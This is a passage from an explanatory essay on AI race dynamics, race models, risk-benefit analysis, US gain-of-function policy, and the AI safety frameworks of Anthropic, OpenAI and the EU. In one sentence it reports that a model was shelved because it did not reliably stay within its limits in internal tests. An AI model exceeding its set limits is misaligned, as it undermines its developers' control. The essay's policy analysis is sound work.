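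The age and health of the people in charge could also bias the decision. Bostrom notes that if they are never very old or ill, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors may do the same.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. The question asked about safety and data security together, so some of the 80 percent may have been thinking mainly of their privacy.

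The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development. People can easily agree that something should be proven safe when the question leaves out what they would have to give up for that proof.

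The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Among the experts, 76 percent thought AI would benefit them personally. Only 24 percent of the public thought so, and 43 percent expected AI to harm them.

These polls are decent evidence that most Americans didn't want the fastest possible development in 2025. They covered only Americans, so they can't show that people elsewhere agree, and none of them asked how much risk people would accept for a benefit such as a cure for cancer.

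### If a rival will build it anyway

A developer may accept all of this and still argue that stopping is pointless because a rival will go ahead. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this argument, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of it. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that fell months behind might never catch up, and because either side could break an agreement too easily.

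Changing the baseline, as the argument does, is right. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 10. The risk of catastrophe is 2 percent if both are careful, 15 percent if one races and 20 percent if both race. A company that races always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one company's expected payoff, depending on how large a loss it assigns to a catastrophe.

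| Loss it counts | Both are careful | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 7.75 | −0.75 | 3 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 1 | −7.5 | −6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | −6.5 | −15 | −16 |

If each company counts a loss of 5, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 3 each, although each would get 4.8 if both were careful. Each can truthfully say that its rival will race, but together they create the danger that each blames on the other. With the earlier figures, society's expected gain is 29 if both companies are careful, and its expected loss is 160 if both race.

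Even if the rival is certain to race, joining the race is bad for society in this example because it raises the risk from 15 to 20 percent. A company that joins can justify its decision to other people only if taking part would lower the risk, perhaps because its system would be much safer and would probably win. Outsiders should want evidence that the risk would fall.

If each company counts a loss of 50, it does better by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or races. They might therefore both be careful or both race. If they race, each accepts an expected loss of 6 because it would expect to lose even more by being careful while its rival raced.

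Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) get a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In their model, when the number of firms is above a certain threshold, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan uses a race model in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that the result could be a global catastrophe.

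If each company counts a loss of 100, it does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

### When rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds similar ranges in a model where two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at speed *g*, a fixed fraction of a firm's maximum development speed. A catastrophe is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

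A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Let λ be the hazard rate of racing, averaged in a way that reflects its cost to the firms. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, the main results are:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't keep pacing.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or pace.
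- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last, but racing regardless of the circumstances can't.

Two tied firms that race increase their profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so a hazard below that amount doesn't deter them. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than that. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes it easier for firms not to outpace it, because they lose less growth by staying level.

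Between the limits, the firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever should the other break the pattern. The threat is weaker if firms can hide new systems until release, since a firm that cheats may build a large lead before its rival notices. Cooperation may also come too late, because a leader whose technology is already far ahead of safety research may prefer racing to a long wait for safety to catch up.

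These firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms counted society's losses too. Firms could therefore keep racing despite a hazard that is far too large for everyone else, so an industry's failure to slow down on its own is poor evidence that the danger is acceptable.

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses only its safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

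Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival succeed. The cost is extra danger in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the two equal gives *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), so the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(*e* × *n*),

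or zero if this is negative. With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity cuts it to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five. Sharing discoveries or merging projects could therefore help a great deal, if they really make rivals mind each other's success less.

Knowing more about rivals makes this race more dangerous. With two teams at full enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each knows the other's skill, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion about openness, but the firms in their model can respond to what they see by slowing down or retaliating. Openness is more likely to help while rivals still have time to respond than in a final sprint.

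The models also give different results for how the number of competitors affects safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2026 model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that extra players make everyone less reckless, and that the main danger comes from having at least two. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the difference comes from the models' assumptions rather than rival schools of thought. Neither model alone is a good enough reason to merge five companies into three.

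In the 2026 model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can spend more on safety. A firm can also make the race safer by credibly committing to a slower pace, since its rivals then have less reason to hurry. According to Bueno de Mesquita, this may explain why companies ask for regulation while investing billions. Rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to skimp on safety, so a company can favor them out of self-interest.

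The leader may still have some time to spare even if a rival won't slow down at all. Gan uses an estimate that puts the leading country only four to eight months ahead, but his plan allows a delay of 12 months because a rival would need about a year to close that gap. His limit applies to every stage of development, since a rival could overtake the leader before the final system is ready.

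## What a full risk-benefit analysis contains

People who defend a dangerous project often promise to balance its risks against its benefits. Nielsen complains that this is "often a platitude", which people use to sound wise before doing what they already planned to do. The promise is harder to fake if they must list the risks and benefits they counted, because readers can then find the entries they disagree with.

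Suppose a company has trained an AI system that is very good at designing vaccines and might, for the same reason, help someone design a virus. The company wants to release it to the public. A full analysis of that decision has ten parts.

### The ten parts

The analysis starts by specifying who would do what, when, and what they could do instead. For example, a company could release its system to everyone, offer it only to laboratories whose staff and security it has checked, or hold it back for six months. Analysts who compare public release only with not releasing the system may approve public release, even though limiting access to checked laboratories could provide most of the benefit with much less danger.

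The analysis next describes the baseline, which is what would happen without the company's system, including the risks. People would still die of infectious diseases, and natural pandemics would still happen. If a rival will release a similar system next year, the company's release adds only one year of vaccines and one year of danger. The company has to measure both against the same baseline, or it may claim credit for lives that the rival's system would have saved.

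Each option also needs its own list of benefits, with a date and a probability for each. A vaccine design helps patients only after somebody tests it, manufactures the vaccine and delivers it. If analysts multiply the harms by their probabilities but treat the benefits as certain, they bias the comparison toward release. Suppose that, after allowing for failures, public release would prevent 100,000 deaths and checked access would prevent 80,000.

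For the harms, analysts should describe each route to catastrophe step by step, estimate a range of probabilities for it, and explain what might interrupt it. For example, a terrorist might trick the system into helping him, or a thief might copy it and strip out its safeguards. Carpenter and colleagues warn against estimating risk only from disasters that have already happened. Writing new scenarios helps, but analysts will miss some routes, so they also need to allow for those and for mistakes in their own reasoning. Suppose they conclude that public release carries a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 20 million people, and that checked access carries a tenth of that chance.

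The expected deaths from public release are then between 40,000 and 200,000. Comparing them with the 100,000 deaths prevented assumes that a death next year counts the same as a death in thirty years, that a pandemic is no worse than the same number of separate deaths, and that people not yet born don't count. The analysts should state these choices, including any discount rate. Otherwise readers may mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts.

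If waiting is one of the options, the analysis has to state what the company would do with the six months and how much safer the system would be at the end. The rate of safety progress, which the timing rule depends on, needs a range too.

The company also has to work out what it could undo. It can switch off a system that customers use over the Internet, but it can't switch off copies they have made. It should decide beforehand who can give the order to stop and what evidence would lead to that order, such as a test in which novices plan an attack much better with the system's help. If it waits until something alarming happens, it will have to make these decisions when stopping could lose it customers.

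A separate entry should show who gains and who is exposed. The company gets the revenue, patients get the vaccines, and everyone faces the risk of a pandemic, including people in countries where the vaccines arrive late. The analysts should also give the developer's break-even risk next to society's.

The analysts can then check what would change their conclusion. On balance, public release saves 60,000 lives if its risk is 0.2 percent and causes 100,000 deaths if its risk is 1 percent. Checked access saves 76,000 lives in the first case and 60,000 in the second. It is the best option at both ends of the range, so the company doesn't have to settle the dispute over the probability. But if an engineered pandemic would kill all 8.3 billion people instead of 20 million, even checked access would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 1 in 100,000. The analysts would learn more by studying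 how bad such a pandemic could get than by arguing over whether the risk is 0.2 or 1 percent.

Finally, someone who doesn't profit from the release should review all of this before the company decides. Reviewers need to see the evidence the company keeps from the public, because without it they can check little more than the calculations. They also need to be free to publish their conclusions.

### The American review of virus experiments

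The fullest official attempt at such an analysis concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an organism so that it gains a new ability or strengthens an old one. Most of this research is harmless, but a dispute over it began after two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

In October 2014, the American government paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread among mammals through the air. The pause followed several accidents with other pathogens at federal laboratories, and was meant to last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and settled on a policy.

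The framework for the study came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2015), whose members approved it unanimously. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to carry out the study. After eight months of work, its leader, Casagrande, presented the results in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016).

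To estimate the risk from accidents, Gryphon's analysts multiplied the probability of an infection outside containment by the probability that the outbreak escapes local control and by the harm a global outbreak would do. They used diagrams of how equipment failures and human errors combine, and models of how epidemics spread. Where published data were lacking, they interviewed laboratory workers.

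They still couldn't say with any confidence how often accidents would happen. Outside scientists' estimates had already differed widely. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory doing this work would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that an infection would escape his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is more than three million times his.

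Gryphon therefore mostly compared the risk of working with a modified virus to that of working with a natural one. Its most useful result was that a flu virus that is as contagious as a pandemic strain and kills at least 5 percent of the people it infects would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain. Many other modifications added little risk. Gryphon also looked at theft and sabotage. Secretly infecting one member of the public just once every 50 to 200 years would add as much risk as all the laboratory accidents, because laboratory workers, unlike the public, have health checks and isolation rules.

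To assess the benefits, the analysts read the literature and interviewed researchers, then asked whether safer methods could achieve the same thing. For experiments that make vaccine viruses grow faster, the answer was clearly no, since manufacturers had no other way to improve flu vaccine production soon. Some coronavirus experiments were also needed to create animals in which scientists could study the human disease. The benefits of making bird flu more contagious were much more controversial. Supporters said the results helped officials judge which natural strains to prepare for, but using them this way also required other scientific advances.

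### Why the two sides could not be compared

Gryphon's study expressed the risks as ratios but only described the benefits. In the May 2016 draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*, NSABB's working group praised the study's thoroughness but noted that nobody had estimated how likely the benefits were or how much good they would do. The group concluded that the study did not allow risks and benefits to be compared directly for any particular project.

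A ratio also depends on the baseline. Suppose an accident with a modified virus would kill 60 people on average. If the baseline is a natural strain that would kill 50, the modification raises the danger by 20 percent and looks almost harmless. With a natural strain that would kill 6 as the baseline, the danger is ten times as high and looks alarming, even though the expected number of deaths from the modified virus is still 60.

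For pandemic flu, Gryphon's main comparison was with the 1918 strain, which killed tens of millions of people, so hardly any modification looked bad by comparison. According to minutes from NSABB (2016), Inglesby objected at a public meeting in January that the 1918 virus should not set the level of acceptable risk. Casagrande answered that readers of the full report could choose another strain for comparison. He also called the estimates of absolute risk the weakest part of the study and advised against basing policy on them. But a government needs at least a rough estimate of absolute risk to decide whether an experiment is worth doing.

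Other critics at the meeting found gaps on both sides:

- David Relman of Stanford University asked whether Gryphon had interviewed scientists who avoid these experiments altogether. It had tried, but got few strong responses, and everyone it interviewed did both kinds of research.
- Kanta Subbarao of NIH said that the study understated the risk of not doing the research. It also left out what the funding pause had cost.
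- Fouchier complained that the analysts had ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his.
- Relman had the opposite worry, that scientists elsewhere would repeat published experiments in less secure laboratories.

Fouchier and Relman could both be right, because an experiment may be quite safe in Rotterdam and much less safe in the laboratories that copy it. A full analysis would have to include the risk in all of these laboratories.

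Inglesby also wanted reviewers to have more time. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* covers only the chapter on accidents. Publishing everything is a weak safeguard if outsiders don't have time to read it before the decision.

The study found that some of the risks fall unevenly. Making a flu virus resistant to antiviral drugs would increase the harm only in rich countries, because poorer countries have few of those drugs. At the meeting, the law professor Alta Charo asked decision makers to take extra care with risks to people who have no say. Michael Selgelid, whom the board had asked for an ethical analysis, proposed that countries doing the research compensate anyone it harms.

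### From a funding pause to a ban

The working group concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. In January it had described that share as research likely to produce a virus that was highly contagious, highly virulent and resistant to control measures. Relman argued for dropping the last condition, since a very contagious virus could start a pandemic even if doctors had drugs against it. By May the group no longer listed resistance as a separate condition.

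The group also proposed that the government fund such research only if the benefits justified the risks and no equally effective, safer method existed. It did not say how large a benefit must be to justify a given risk. It recommended collecting data on laboratory accidents, which would have filled one of the largest gaps in Gryphon's study.

The Department of Health and Human Services adopted most of these principles in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause. A department committee would review projects that scientists "reasonably anticipated" would create a more dangerous pandemic virus. The committee reviewed only a few projects in the next five years. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office criticized the department for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024.

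In May 2025, as that policy was about to take effect, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave his staff 120 days to write new rules, but they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published in July 2026, lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making an organism more contagious, bringing back an extinct one, or creating mirror organisms. The government won't fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if serious harm to society could follow. Borderline projects need a full risk-benefit assessment, a plan for reducing the risk, and a review by a new independent body.

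Reviewers may have to weigh risks and benefits to decide whether this ban applies. In a footnote, the government tells people to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm to society. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, similarly describes the banned research as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits".

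The policy has some of the parts that Gryphon's study lacked. If a project unexpectedly turns dangerous, scientists have to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared safe, and it has to publish a yearly report. However, the scientists who want to do a project write its risk-benefit assessment with a committee from their own institution. Committee members may not have a conflict of interest with the research, but their employer still wants the grant.

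Scientists disagree about the result. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies define the criteria objectively and apply them openly. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) left suspended projects on hold until agencies issued guidance and set up the review body.

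### What AI companies and the EU require

Under the main rules for dangerous AI models, developers mostly ask whether a model's risk is low enough, and they don't have to measure its benefits.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3 replaces that promise with published safety goals and regular Risk Reports on what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what protects against that. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

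The condition about competitors adds a baseline to the decision, since a pause achieves less if a rival continues. Anthropic's leaders may also consider the benefits, as Amodei's essays suggest, but the company doesn't publish an estimate of them, so a reader of a Risk Report can't work out how much danger they would justify. Anthropic has been more cautious than the condition about competitors requires, because it delayed training its next model even though leads in the industry are short.

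SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, reviewed the chemical and biological section of the February 2026 report and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The reviewers worked from an unredacted version, which a useful review needs. Anthropic still makes the final decision.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, defines a model's capability as High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. This baseline stays fixed when competitors release dangerous models, so their releases don't make OpenAI's model look less dangerous by comparison.

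But OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company's leaders decide, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

OpenAI made two hard decisions of this kind in 2026. In September, *Path to Astra* identified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the full abilities, much like the checked access in the vaccine example. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

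Both decisions may well have been right, but OpenAI's framework allowed it to make them without estimating what the public would gain from either model. It therefore didn't have to find out how much the public lost when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though knowing this would help it decide how much to spend on fixing the problem.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, fills in the details. Signatories have to consider the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They write scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They can go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by criteria they set in advance, with a margin for error, but they don't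 have to weigh the benefits.

Signatories must also let qualified outsiders test a model, unless it resembles one that is known to be safe enough or they can't find suitable evaluators. They report to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. This is the strongest outside check of the three, although each developer still proposes its own limit on risk.

The table compares these rules with the American review of 2016.

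| Part | US virus review | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and alternatives | Compared with safer experiments | Partly: continue or pause | Partly: release, restrict or hold back | Partly: proceed, restrict or withdraw |
| Baseline | Natural viruses | Partly: what competitors do | For biology, the tools of 2021 | Partly: similar models already in use |
| Benefits of each path | Described, not measured | No comparable estimate | No estimate required | No estimate required |
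| Routes and probabilities | Routes and relative risks | Routes, with risk mostly in words | Routes and capability thresholds | Scenarios, likelihood and severity |
| Values and discounting | Values listed, no weights | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Timing and safety progress | Little | Published safety goals | Little | Forecasts of when risk will rise |
| Stopping conditions | Continuing oversight | Depend partly on competitors | Thresholds, with an exception for competitors | Stop if risk is unacceptable |
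| Who gains, who is exposed | Discussed | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Sensitivity of the verdict | Tested for risks only | Not required | Not required | Margin for error |
| Independent review | Outside firm and public meetings | Outside review of some reports | Mainly internal | Outside testers and regulator |

### Fixed limits or case-by-case weighing

The companies and the EU could defend most of the gaps in the table. If a developer may go ahead only when the risk is below a fixed limit, nobody has to estimate the benefits, choose a discount rate or work out who gains. Proposals to cap the monthly risk from AI rely on the same idea.

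There are good reasons to set fixed limits on risk. Whoever weighs each case separately usually wants the project to go ahead, and an optimistic estimate of the benefits can justify almost any risk. A limit set before anyone knows which project it will stop is harder to relax for that project. It also protects people who never agreed to take the risk.

Weighing projects case by case can also miss how their risks add up. A government that approves twenty projects one at a time, each with a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, accepts a combined risk of 9.5 percent. It could prevent this by limiting the total risk instead of limiting each project's risk separately.

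The main reply is that whoever chooses a limit is already weighing risks against benefits. Nobody could explain why the limit should be 1 percent a month instead of 0.01 percent without mentioning what people would give up. A limit used alone would also let a company take a risk just under it for a trivial gain, and would forbid a risk just over it that might stop a plague. The U.S. government's virus rules offer a faster review in emergencies when the benefits exceed the risks.

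A limit on risk is also hard to enforce, because somebody has to measure the risk. Gan notes that rules about how much computing power a company uses for safety research are easier to check. But if the research achieves little, the technology arrives on schedule under those rules and is more dangerous than planned, whereas a limit on risk would keep the danger the same and lengthen the delay. A regulator has to choose between risking more danger and risking a longer delay.

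An analysis can use a fixed limit to rule out the largest risks and weigh costs against benefits for smaller ones. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally unacceptable when an industry imposes it on the public. Below that limit, companies must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

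In the vaccine example, a limit of 0.1 percent would rule out public release but allow checked access, though the company would still have to show that checked access was better than waiting. A limit of 0.01 percent would rule out both. Under the original figures, the stricter limit would lead to between 60,000 and 76,000 more deaths on balance, so whoever chose it would need a reason, such as a serious chance that the pandemic would kill far more than 20 million people.
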